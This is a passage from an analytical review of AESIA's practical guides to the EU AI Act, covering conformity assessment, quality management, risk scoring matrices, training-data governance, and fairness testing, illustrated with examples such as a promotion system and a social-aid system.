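6. After approval, the body carries out periodic audits and reviews planned changes to the quality management system or the AI system.

A provider can appeal a refusal, but it cannot resubmit the same application. Small firms and start-ups pay reduced fees. Guide 3 describes the five-year renewal cycle for medical devices but omits the AI Act's four-year limit on certificates for Annex III systems.

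#### The attendance system

According to AESIA, the provider of this system can choose either procedure if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. Under Article 43, the provider must also have applied the standard in full to have this choice. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess the restricted part.

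In December 2025 the answer was always no, because there were no such standards or specifications to apply. Guide 3 also mentions that no notified body had yet been designated under the AI Act. The provider of the attendance system therefore needed an assessment that nobody could carry out. AESIA reports both facts but does not point out this consequence. The duties did not apply yet, so no company was breaking the law, but a practical guide should have warned biometrics companies about a possible delay.

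The quality management standard that the Commission announced in October 2026 probably does not solve this problem, because Article 43 refers to standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and quality management comes under Article 17.

The worked example is not enough for two kinds of provider. The first is a company that sells a biometric system to the police or immigration authorities, which cannot choose its notified body because a market surveillance authority takes on that role. The second is a company whose product sorts people into categories or recognises emotions. Guide 3 discusses only biometric identification under this heading, but Article 43 applies the same rule to all three groups of biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III.

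#### The insulin pump

The pump's manufacturer follows the procedure in the Medical Devices Regulation, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it, so there is no separate AI assessment. The body also gets some of the powers in Annex VII, including access to data, additional tests and, as a last resort, access to the model. A medical notified body must first show that it meets some of the AI Act's conditions for notified bodies.

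Certification takes a long time even without the AI requirements. AESIA puts the average for medical devices in Spain at 6 to 12 months, lately up to 18, but gives no source. The English text attributes the increase to "the AI Act on medical devices", which does not exist. A translator or editor apparently replaced every "Regulation" with the name of the AI Act, since a footnote changes the name of the Medical Devices Regulation in the same way. The delay therefore comes from medical device law, and the AI requirements could add to it. Spain has only one notified body for medical devices.

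Addleshaw Goddard give 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI systems in products. If certification takes 18 months, a manufacturer that wants to launch a new pump on that date has to apply by early February 2027, with its AI documentation ready. After approval, the notified body audits the manufacturer every year and can arrive unannounced.

Other manufacturers may also have to use a notified body because AI standards are missing. Toy makers can normally assess their own products if they follow all the relevant toy standards. AESIA explains that they can't do this for an AI toy until standards or common specifications also cover the AI requirements.

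### The quality management system

Both procedures start with the quality management system, a company's written policies, procedures and instructions for doing its work consistently. Article 17 lists 13 elements of this system. AESIA's *Quality management system guideline* (2025), the English Guide 4, goes through each element and suggests who could be responsible for it.

| Article 17(1) | Element | Suggested responsibility |
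|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance strategy, including changes to the system | Legal staff, with help from designers |
| (b) | Design and design checks | Design team |
| (c) | Development and quality control | Development team |
| (d) | Testing and validation | Quality assurance or security testers |
| (e) | Technical specifications and standards | Legal and technical staff |
| (f) | Data management | Chief data officer or AI system owner |
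| (g) | Risk management | Chief risk officer or AI system owner |
| (h) | Post-market monitoring | Quality assurance |
| (i) | Reporting serious incidents | Quality manager |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | Data protection officer or legal staff |
| (k) | Record-keeping | Compliance team |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | Human resources |
| (m) | Accountability | Management assigns the roles above |

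For many of these elements, Guide 4 mainly refers readers to the other technical guides, but its advice on test records is more concrete. Each record should include the versions of the data and the model, the expected and actual results, whether the system passed and how serious any failure was. For the attendance system, a record might show that the model had to recognise 99 out of 100 employees in poor light but recognised only 96. This would be a serious failure because people could lose wages. The record of the next test would refer to this one and describe the correction.

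The section on resources is weaker. It follows ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, and covers staff, equipment, knowledge and even lighting and noise, but it doesn't explain security of supply, which Article 17 explicitly mentions. Any company whose product depends on another firm's model or cloud service, as the Airbus assistant in the sandbox depends on Gemini, needs a plan for what happens if the supplier changes the model, withdraws it or raises the price. Human resources is an odd choice of department to manage that plan.

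Guide 4 also told sandbox participants to list the Spanish technical guides among the specifications they had applied. Other companies can do the same to show how they worked, but this gives them no presumption of conformity.

Readers who want more detail could turn to the draft European standard, but the English foreword misnumbers it as prEN 18228. The Spanish original, AESIA's *Guía del sistema de gestión de la calidad*, gives the correct number, prEN 18286. The draft came out on 30 October 2025, about six weeks before the guides. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, it turns Article 17 into specific controls that a company can put in place and audit.

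Companies that already have a quality management system under other EU laws do not need a second one. The pump's manufacturer can add the AI elements to the quality management system it already has for medical devices. Banks can largely rely on their existing governance rules, but they still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

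#### What small firms can scale down

Article 17 lets a provider adapt its quality management system to its size, but the system must still be rigorous enough to ensure compliance. A small company can use fewer people and simpler procedures, but it must still do the testing. AESIA suggests that one person, the AI system manager, could be responsible for both data and risk management, and that product managers could oversee design.

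AESIA advises companies of every size to keep the testing team separate from the designers and developers. The advice is sound because people tend to overlook their own mistakes, but a company with three engineers cannot follow it literally. Such a company could ask an engineer who did not build a component to test it, or pay an outsider to do so.

The Act makes a further concession to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, by letting them meet some elements of Article 17 in a simplified way. The Commission is supposed to specify which elements. Guide 4 quotes the recital on this but does not propose a simplified version of its own. It also predates the Digital Omnibus, so its account of the law may be out of date. The European Commission's *Article 17* page has the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks any amended passages.

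## Risk management, worked through a staff promotion system (Guide 5)

The quality management system must include a risk management system, and Article 9 sets out what it must contain. Guide 5 (AESIA, 2025) explains how to build one, mainly through the invented AI system that evaluates employees for promotion. The guide gives figures for this example, so readers can check how the method works.

### What Article 9 requires

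Article 9 requires a continuous risk management process. The provider starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the AI system as intended. It must also evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and any found by monitoring the system after sale, and then take measures to address the risks. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

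The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "as far as technically feasible". Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds suitable controls. It also informs deployers about the risks and trains them where appropriate. The risk that remains, called residual risk, must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not explain how to combine them. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines. AESIA therefore had to choose a method itself, and it multiplies probability by severity.

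### The eight steps

AESIA's procedure follows general risk management standards such as ISO 31000. For the promotion system, it works like this:

1. **Risk appetite.** The provider decides how much risk it will accept. AESIA recommends a very low level for the insulin pump and would allow a much higher one for a system that recommends films. It sets the promotion system's appetite at 4 on a scale that ends at 15.
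2. **Context.** The provider lists the legal, technical and organisational conditions that could create risks. Here the main ones are the employees' rights to non-discrimination and to data protection.
3. **Components.** It divides the system into parts, which can include people. AESIA picks the training data and the data owner, the person responsible for the data.
4. **Threats.** It asks what could go wrong with each part. The training data could contain too many or too few examples of some group, which could lead to discriminatory promotions. The data owner could leak employees' personal data, deliberately or by accident.
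5. **Scoring.** It rates each risk's probability from 1 to 3 and its impact from 1 to 5, multiplies the two and compares the result with the appetite.
6. **Response.** It reduces the risk, accepts it, avoids it by giving up the system, or transfers it, for example through insurance. It then sets dates for the measures, starting with the most important.
7. **Residual risk.** It documents what remains and reports it in the information for deployers.
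8. **Review.** It repeats the process at fixed intervals and adds new risks.

Choosing the risk appetite before scoring the risks is sensible, because a company that already knew its risk scores could pick a limit that they all meet. The steps on identifying and scoring risks do not discuss misuse, such as a manager using promotion scores to decide whom to dismiss. AESIA mentions misuse only in an annex. The table showing where the guide covers each paragraph also refers readers to section 5.5 for risk response, but that section does not exist, and the advice is in section 4.5.

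### Scoring the two risks

AESIA rates the leak's probability at 3 because the company has no access controls on its training database and no protection against outside attackers. It rates the impact at 4 because disclosure would violate a fundamental right. Multiplying the two gives a risk score of 12, three times the risk appetite.

The company then introduces role-based access control, which lets employees see only the data they need for their jobs. AESIA asks readers to assume that this lowers the score to 4. It says the control reduces the probability, which must therefore have fallen from 3 to 1.

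AESIA rates discriminatory promotion 3 for probability and 3 for impact, which gives a score of 9, but does not explain either rating. The impact rating is hard to reconcile with the 4 for the leak, since non-discrimination is a fundamental right too, and an employee who unfairly misses a promotion can lose income for years. The guide's text also doesn't work through a measure that would lower the score, although AESIA refers readers to a companion spreadsheet for more detailed examples.

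The full grid has 15 cells. Scores in bold are within the appetite of 4.

| Probability | Impact 1: very low or none | Impact 2: low | Impact 3: medium | Impact 4: high | Impact 5: very high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: unlikely** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** (leak, with access controls) | 5 |
| **2: probable** | **2** | **4** | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **3: very likely** | **3** | 6 | 9 (discrimination) | 12 (leak, at first) | 15 |

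### What an appetite of 4 means in practice

Only seven cells pass. A company that sets its appetite at 4 has therefore adopted these rules, which AESIA does not spell out:

- It accepts very low impacts at any probability.
- It accepts low impacts unless they are very likely.
- It accepts medium and high impacts only if they are unlikely.
- It never accepts critical impacts.

Reducing the likelihood of discrimination from "very likely" to "probable" would lower its score only to 6, which is still too high to pass. If the impact stays at 3, the provider has to make discrimination unlikely.

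The rule on critical impacts matters more for other systems, such as insulin pumps. A risk with an impact of 5 scores at least 5, so the provider cannot make it acceptable by lowering its probability alone. With a risk appetite of 3, which AESIA gives as an example of a low value, the same is true of an impact of 4. An insulin pump will always have some chance, however small, of a failure that kills the patient. The manufacturer could reduce the impact of some failures, for example with a fixed limit on each dose. For the rest, it would have to abandon the product, raise its appetite or underrate the impact. Part of the problem is that there are only three levels of probability, so "unlikely" has to cover both a one-in-twenty chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

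AESIA is also unclear about whether a score can equal the limit. It describes a score of 4 as "below" an appetite of 4, and the Spanish original has the same mistake. If scores had to be below 4, only five cells would pass and the leak would still be too risky. Companies that accept a score equal to the limit should say so in writing.

The improvement in the leak's score looks optimistic too. AESIA identified the threat as a leak by the data owner, who would normally keep access under the new controls. If the probability fell only to 2, the score would be 8, twice the appetite. The company could also replace names with codes and delete details the system does not need, so that a leak would reveal less. If this lowered the impact to 2, a probability of 2 would bring the score within the appetite. It would also fit better with Article 9, which puts design changes first.

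### Why multiplying the ratings is a problem

The ratings are ranks, so an impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that ranks can only put things in order, so multiplying them gives a number with no defined meaning.

The choice of numbers can change which risk looks worse. On AESIA's scales, a very likely risk with a low impact scores 6, and an unlikely risk with a critical impact scores 5. If a company instead numbered the five impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order would stay the same, but the scores would be 6 and 16, and the second risk would look far worse.

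A grid can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats an example based on a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard's grid would probably rate the first as a medium risk and the second as high, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

The same can happen on AESIA's grid. A company might count a leak of 10 employees' files as low impact and a leak of 1,000 as high, and call a yearly probability below 10% unlikely and one above 50% very likely. A 9% chance of leaking 1,000 files would then score 4 and pass, while a 60% chance of leaking 10 files would score 6 and fail, even though the first would expose an average of 90 people a year and the second only six.

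The best-known criticism of these grids is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which showed mathematically that a typical grid may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Grids can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is probably common in AI systems. Cox recommends using grids cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. Krisper would abandon them and estimate real quantities, with a range for the uncertainty.

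Krisper's alternative suits leaks and hardware faults, because companies can often find figures for them. It is harder to apply to discrimination or human dignity, because there is no obvious unit of harm. Gasiola and colleagues think quantification can be used for fundamental rights, but only as part of a wider balancing exercise that considers severity first.

AESIA anticipates some of this criticism. It calls scoring "a qualitative and subjective exercise" and asks companies to be consistent rather than numerically precise. That is a fair defence of using scores to decide which risks to discuss first. But AESIA also tells companies to define their risk appetite quantitatively, and it uses the product to decide when they can stop reducing a risk, even though a rough score is a poor basis for that decision.

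Companies can keep the scales without multiplying the scores. Before scoring anything, they can go through the 15 cells, decide which combinations of probability and impact they would accept, and write down why. A company might still end up with the seven cells above, but it would have chosen them deliberately.

### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

The provider of the promotion system sets the risk appetite, although employees would suffer any harm. If it chose 9 instead of 4, the risk of discrimination would pass without any change to the system. At 12, which AESIA calls high, 14 of the 15 cells would pass. AESIA advises a low appetite where the possible harm is serious, but it sets no maximum. Providers of promotion systems assess their own conformity, so no outside body has to check the figure before the system goes on sale.

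Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if providers and deployers control how risk is measured. Their main concern is that companies will classify risky systems as harmless, but a company could manipulate its scores in the same way.

The standard for acceptability is also unclear. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2022 paper on the draft law, uses a definition of acceptable risk based on "the current values of society". AESIA defines risk appetite in its glossary as what an organisation will accept "in pursuit of its mission". A company could therefore accept a risk in good faith under AESIA's definition even if the risk is unacceptable by society's current values.

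Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that these decisions involve value judgements and that providers have a commercial interest in making them cheaply. They wanted detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected. The European Parliament had proposed involving experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, but the adopted Article 9 does not mention them. AESIA recommends consulting stakeholders at every stage but does not specifically suggest asking them about risk appetite, where employee representatives could probably contribute most.

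Another option is to stop treating the score as final. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes estimating likelihood and severity first, then applying a separate balancing test to decide whether the system is suitable. The promotion system's provider would have to explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk to employees, even if the score was 4.

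### When a provider can stop

According to AESIA, a company can accept a risk within its risk appetite without adding more controls. Article 9 seems to require more. If a cheap design change would reduce the leak's score from 4 to 2, the provider probably has to make it, because the change is technically feasible.

There was a similar dispute over medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that manufacturers used to leave risks alone if they scored low for probability and severity. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers take costs into account, because EU law required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". The industry group for notified bodies then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

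The draft AI Act also said "as far as possible". The adopted version has Parliament's wording, "as far as technically feasible", but not its proposal that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable. It is therefore unclear how much weight companies can give to cost. AESIA lets them consider cost when they choose measures, but does not discuss this conflict. A careful provider would list the further design changes it considered for each remaining risk and explain why it rejected them.

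The provider must also judge the residual risk of the whole system, and comparing risks one at a time does not do that. A system with twenty separate risks that each score 4 would pass, although an employee would be exposed to all of them. Adding the scores would not help, because they are ranks. AESIA comes closest to addressing this when it suggests abandoning a system if the number and seriousness of its risks are too high, but it does not explain how to decide when they are.

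#### Insurance

Transferring a risk does not make it acceptable under Article 9 either. In AESIA's example, a company hires an outside firm to protect its data, and the firm compensates the company if someone tampers with the data. This agreement is garbled in the English version but clear in AESIA's Spanish text. An employee who loses a promotion because of the tampering gets none of the money. Liability insurance could help compensate employees, but only after they have been harmed.

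AESIA acknowledges that risk transfer is a way to manage risks to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people. The guide still lists transfer among the possible responses to the leak of employees' data. Companies should leave it out when they deal with risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### The annexes

Annexes make up more than a third of the guide and are the best source of ideas for the identification step. Annex A covers the context, including the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that AI systems are most likely to affect, with examples for most of them. In one example that is particularly relevant to promotion, a court found discrimination because a company's algorithm treated absences for strikes, illness or childcare like any other absence. A provider that uses attendance data to recommend promotions could make the same mistake.

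The same annex of the guide needs checking against the Act. AESIA treats emotion recognition in job selection as a risk that companies can reduce with safeguards. But the Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, so a promotion system that judged employees' emotions from video would be illegal whatever its risk score. AESIA also places toys and other regulated products in Annex II, as the draft Act did, but they are in Annex I of the adopted Act. Annex II is now a list of criminal offences.

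Annex B lists about 50 common components of AI systems, from training data to cloud providers. Annex C describes sources of risk such as poor explanations, excessive automation, unsuitable data and hardware faults. Some of its examples, including delays and higher costs, are business risks, which a company should keep separate from risks to people.

Annex D suggests controls in nine groups. Some are technical, such as detecting malicious training data, and others are organisational, such as involving users in development. It also recommends a way for people harmed by the system's decisions to obtain redress, which protects employees more than the company's insurance does.

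Annex E gives effectiveness indicators for the risk management steps and the controls. Most of these indicators count activity, such as the number of experts involved or malicious users detected, which is a weak measure of effectiveness. A rise in detected malicious users could mean better defences or more attackers. None of the indicators would show whether the promotion system discriminates less than before. The last two annexes contain a glossary and a sample risk management policy.

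### Tests with thresholds set in advance

Article 9 requires providers to test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. Otherwise, a provider could look at the results and choose a threshold the system already meets. AESIA advises planning the tests during design and running them during implementation. It refers readers to the guides on accuracy and robustness for the metrics and does not set a threshold for the promotion system.

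For example, the provider could set a threshold that changing only an employee's sex should alter the recommendation in fewer than 1% of cases. It would then take a random sample of 300 employee profiles, copy each with the sex changed, and compare the results. If no recommendation changes, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If even one changes, a sample of 300 is too small to support that claim.

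This would also give the provider some evidence for its probability rating, which in AESIA's example is an assumption. But a system that penalised absences for childcare could pass the test and still disadvantage women, so the provider would need other tests too, including checks for bias in the training data.

Companies may also test a system in real conditions before launch. AESIA explains that participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. For a promotion system, the employer should make sure refusing does not affect anyone's career, because employees may feel unable to say no.

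### Minors and other vulnerable groups

Providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. AESIA tells them to ask whether minors will use the system or be affected by it, and to include the resulting risks in the identification, scoring and response steps. Its examples are school admissions and social aid, where a decision about a parent can affect a child who never uses the system. A promotion system will directly affect few minors other than young workers and apprentices.

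Article 9 also mentions other vulnerable groups, but AESIA's section on this duty covers only minors. The other groups are probably more important for the promotion system. Annex A includes the example of a system that analyses speech in video interviews and gives lower marks to applicants with a speech disability. If a promotion system uses recorded interviews, its provider should score that risk separately, since good average results could hide it.

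## Training data and bias (Guide 7)

In the promotion example, the risk of discrimination came from the training data, which Article 10 regulates. AESIA's *Guía de datos y gobernanza de datos* (2025), or Guide 7, explains how to comply with that article. Its examples are the promotion system, the insulin pump and the attendance system. The social aid system from Guide 2 is a harder test of Guide 7's advice on bias, because a wrong decision can leave a household without money.

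### Training, validation and test data

AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025) uses past applications for social aid to explain the three sets of data that Article 10 covers:

- The model learns from the training data, which are applications that the authority granted or refused. They include income, education, occupation, area and written reports.
- Developers use the validation data to check the trained model and adjust settings that it does not learn by itself. This helps them notice if the model has merely memorised its training cases.
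- They use the test data for an independent check before launch. These are past applications too, but different ones.

AESIA adds that validation data can be a subset of the training data. The Act allows this, but developers should set those cases aside before training, or they will be checking the model on cases it was trained on.

Under Article 10, the data must also suit the place and circumstances in which people will use the system. Applications from Madrid may not be enough for a system meant for rural Galicia. If a system involves no training, these requirements apply only to its test data.

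AESIA tells deployers that control the input data to take the same measures as providers, but Article 26 requires less of them. It says their input data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and AESIA's summary leaves out the requirement to be representative.

### Design choices and the origin of the data

AESIA divides a project into five phases: deciding what information the system needs, collecting the data, preparing them, making them available to developers, and deleting them. It doesn't give much advice on design choices. The section listed for this topic in a cross-reference table is short and contains little more than a diagram of the phases.

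Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. For this duty, the table points to the first phase, where AESIA lists blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen as data for the insulin pump but does not discuss assumptions. These assumptions matter a great deal for social aid, where a past refusal could mean that a household did not need help, that it missed a deadline or that an official made a mistake. If developers treat every refusal as a lack of need, the model will also learn from refusals caused by missed deadlines and mistakes.

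The advice on collection is more useful. AESIA recommends using several sources, because a model trained on one may work badly on data from elsewhere. If a company has several copies of the same information, it should choose the most reliable one and make someone responsible for it. However, Article 10 also requires providers to consider why any personal data was originally collected. AESIA covers this only with a general reminder about data protection law, which is not enough help for an authority that wants to train a model on tax records or doctors' reports.

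### Labelling

A label is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "grant" or "refuse". AESIA compares four ways of producing labels. In-house experts give a company the most control but take up its staff's time, and outside experts cost more. Crowdsourcing is cheap, but the quality of the labels is less certain and attackers may be able to corrupt the data. With automatic labelling, people need to check a random sample.

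In the promotion example, data scientists decide who deserved a promotion, using criteria agreed with human resources. An annex recommends checking whether two people would give the same answer when labels depend on expert opinion, but AESIA does not suggest this check in the example. A public authority could ask two caseworkers to decide the same 200 old applications separately. If they disagreed on 40, one label in five would depend on which caseworker decided the application.

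### Cleaning the data

The most detailed part of the guide covers data quality. The company chooses quality criteria for each item of data, defines checks, programs them, reports the results and fixes the problems. The annexes describe 18 criteria with formulas, which AESIA took from the international standard ISO/IEC 5259-2. A small firm could put many of the formulas into a spreadsheet straight away.

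It should check them first, because the worked example contains mistakes. The promotion system has four checks, and each needs a score of at least 0.90:

| Check | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of records with an employment status | 0.98 |
| Share of records with a start date | 0.92 |
| Share of records with a leaving date | 0.94 |
| Share of date pairs in the right order | 0.97 |

All four pass, but two of the results make little sense. AESIA says every employee must have a start date and recommends a minimum of 100% for essential data, so the start date score of 0.92 should fail. It also says only former employees should have a leaving date, yet the check counts everyone. If the data were correct, a score of 0.94 would mean that 94% of the people in the data had left the company, and a company with mostly current staff would fail. The check should instead measure the share of former employees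 who have a leaving date.

Some of the formulas are also confusing. "Class label accuracy" is the share of samples with a wrong label, so a low score is good. A company that applied the 0.90 minimum to it would accept only data with at least 90% wrong labels. For the balance between categories, AESIA describes the largest difference in size divided by the average size, but the formula divides the average by the largest difference, which means dividing by zero if all the categories are the same size.

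Overall scores can also hide whose data are missing. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees joined through a takeover. If the company has start dates for only 38 of them but for 882 of the other 900, its score is still 0.92. AESIA warns in an annex that uneven gaps like these can cause bias, but the example's checks would not find them. Companies should calculate each score separately for the groups that matter.

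### Representativeness and gaps

AESIA sensibly defines representativeness as how well a sample reflects the target population. But its only formula divides the number of relevant attributes in the sample by the total number of attributes, and does not compare the sample with the population. A set of aid applications whose ten columns are all relevant would get a perfect score even if every applicant lived on the same street.

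A company can instead compare a group's share of applicants with its share of the training data. If an ethnic minority makes up 20% of a region's applicants but only 8% of the training cases, the data clearly underrepresent it. AESIA describes a similar comparison for age groups in another annex, but doesn't suggest how large a difference is acceptable or how many cases a small group needs.

The guide's example of stratified sampling is also misleading. This method divides the data into groups and draws cases from each, so that chance doesn't leave out small groups. In AESIA's example, the company instead trains separate systems for factory and office workers, which is a different technique.

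AESIA advises companies to list the gaps in their data, work with the people affected to rank them, and plan how to fix them. This works for empty fields, but not for people who never appear in the data. For example, households that gave up on a difficult application form would be missing even if every field in the data were filled in. AESIA describes this type of bias but offers no formula to detect it. An authority could look for it by comparing its applicants with census figures for low-income households.

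### Testing aid decisions for bias

AESIA considers bias analysis essential for every system and divides it into three steps: looking for sources of bias, measuring it and deciding what to do. The guide's main text describes bias as an imbalance in the data. *La gobernanza de datos y de IA*, an article by Chaveli Donet in the Spanish data protection agency's journal, takes a broader view and identifies how bias can enter at each stage of an AI system's life. The annexes are closer to this view.

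AESIA is right that companies need not correct every imbalance, but it is too lenient in leaving the decision entirely to context. Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures against biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The cross-reference table links this duty to the section on data quality, probably because point (g) covered data gaps in the draft Act.

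The annex on measurement gives several definitions of fairness for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. In an invented example, an authority tests its aid system on 1,000 past applications for which experts have already established who was entitled to aid.

| Applicants | Entitled, granted | Entitled, refused | Not entitled, granted | Not entitled, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (800) | 360 | 40 | 40 | 360 |
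| Minority (200) | 90 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

Three of AESIA's measures give different results:

| Measure | Share it compares | Majority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All applicants who get aid | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Equality of opportunity | Entitled applicants who get aid | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Predictive equality | Applicants without entitlement who get aid | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 points |

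AESIA writes equality of opportunity as P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=n), where Ŷ=1 means the system grants aid, Y=1 means the applicant is entitled to it, and m and n are the two groups. A fourth measure, equalised odds, requires both equality of opportunity and predictive equality.

The system refuses a quarter of entitled minority applicants but only a tenth of entitled majority applicants, and an authority that checked only demographic parity would miss this difference. AESIA warns that parity does not guarantee equally good predictions, but does not recommend a measure for any of its example systems. For social aid, equality of opportunity is probably the best measure, because refusing a household entitled to help is the most serious mistake.

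A company has to choose among the measures because it cannot require all of them at once. If the developers corrected the system so that it granted aid to 90% of entitled applicants and 10% of the others in both groups, it would satisfy equalised odds. But it would grant aid to 50% of the majority and 58% of the minority, because a larger share of minority applicants is entitled. The system would now have a demographic parity gap of 8 percentage points.

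AESIA does not set a threshold either. A system might count as impartial if the differences stay within a "sufficiently small" limit. With a limit of 5 points, the original system would fail on equality of opportunity, but with a limit of 20 it would pass on every measure. As with risk appetite, the provider chooses the limit, but Article 9 requires it to choose before testing.

### Would these tests find the problem?

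Tests can reveal this bias only if they include enough cases. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 7 to 23 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A test with 100 applications in the same proportions would include only 12 entitled minority applicants. The system would refuse three of them, compared with four of the 40 entitled majority applicants, and the authority could not tell whether the difference was due to bias or chance. AESIA says tests should be large enough to be statistically significant but gives no sample sizes.

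The tests also depend on correct labels. In Guide 2, the training, validation and test data all come from the authority's past decisions. Suppose officials had wrongly refused the same 30 minority applicants. The records would then label them as not entitled, and the system would appear to grant aid to all 90 entitled minority applicants (100%). It would seem to favour the minority, and the test would miss the discrimination because the system's refusals matched the officials'.

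The authority can avoid this by asking caseworkers to decide a sample of old applications again without seeing the original result. AESIA mentions double-blind reviews of expert labels in an annex, but does not connect them with the fairness measures. For a system trained on past decisions, the review should come before those measures.

Removing ethnic origin from the data does not solve the problem either. AESIA explains that other details can reveal it, just as a job title or "Mr" and "Mrs" can reveal a person's sex. The aid system uses area as an input, which could stand in for ethnic origin. AESIA therefore suggests testing results against outside data, such as census figures by postcode. It also recommends checking combinations of groups, because a system could treat women and minorities fairly overall but still disadvantage minority women.

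### When companies may use sensitive data

To run the test in the example, the authority must know which applicants belong to the minority. Ethnic origin is one of the "special categories" of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, along with health, religion, political opinions and some others. The GDPR generally prohibits using such data but allows exceptions, including for a substantial public interest recognised in EU or national law. Sex and age are not special categories, so companies can test for bias against women or older people without relying on an exception, though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

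The AI Act provides such an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It was in Article 10(5) when the guide came out, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is the official text of the Omnibus, the old conditions still apply. The use must be strictly necessary, and an organisation must meet all of these conditions:

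- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No third party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
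- It records why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

The Commission had proposed lowering the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". EU data protection authorities recommended the stricter test in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the legislators restored it.

The Omnibus also extended the exception from providers of high-risk systems to their deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. In the social aid example, the authority can now run the test itself, which helps because it has the applicants' data and its software supplier may not. It could ask a sample of applicants to state their ethnic origin voluntarily, replace their names with codes, count the results and then delete the individual answers. It would have to watch for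 differences between the people who answered and those who did not.

Parts of the guide's advice on sensitive data are now out of date. AESIA told companies in the sandbox that they could not rely on the exception in Article 10 to use such data before August 2026, though they could look for another legal basis. The sandbox therefore provides little evidence that the guide's advice on the exception works. According to Recital 9 of the Omnibus, the new exception should already apply, so that providers can prepare before the high-risk duties start.

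Two other passages were wrong from the start. AESIA claims that the Act requires anonymisation unless it would "significantly" affect the detection of bias, and *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* (Valín, 2026) repeats this advice. That word is not in the article AESIA quotes, and probably comes from the draft Act. The condition in the adopted text is whether other data would be effective, so a provider should record whether they would be. AESIA also recommends encrypting data sent to third parties, although the exception does not allow organisations to send them these data. A company that wants an outside auditor to run its bias test should get legal advice first.

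### Correcting the bias

AESIA lists many remedies for bias. Developers can collect more cases from underrepresented groups, give those cases more weight, or penalise differences between groups during training. They can also use a different decision threshold for each group, or train a separate model for each.

The guide does not match these remedies to causes. Extra cases can help if the minority makes up too little of the data. If the labels are wrong, the authority needs to correct them, because extra cases would only add more unfair decisions.

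Separate thresholds and models also raise legal problems that AESIA does not discuss. The authority would have to know every future applicant's ethnic origin, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It would also treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their ethnic origin, which could be illegal discrimination. It would be safer to correct the labels and training data first, then retrain the model and repeat the test on new cases.

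### Recording where the data came from

In the guide, AESIA tells companies to record the data's versions and updates, when they acquired the data, the data's statistical properties and every step of their preparation. Companies should also record whether the data include personal information, how they protect it and how someone might misuse it. They should name the person responsible for each measure.

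AESIA doesn't provide a template, but an invented entry for the aid system could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Applications to the regional authority, 2019 to 2024 |
| Original purpose | Deciding who was entitled to aid |
| Cases | 48,000 received, 1,200 duplicates removed |
| Labels | Original decisions, with 2,000 reviewed by two caseworkers |
| Known gaps | Few applications from people without a fixed address |
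| Person responsible | Head of the benefits data team |

The records also have to cover deletion. In AESIA's example, a former employee has a legal right to have their data deleted. The company assesses the effect on the remaining data, informs the teams that hold copies, deletes the data everywhere and writes a report. AESIA also advises companies that delete a whole dataset to check whether someone could recover the data from the trained model. If so, deleting the files would not be enough to protect the people in them.

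## Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Guides 9 to 11)

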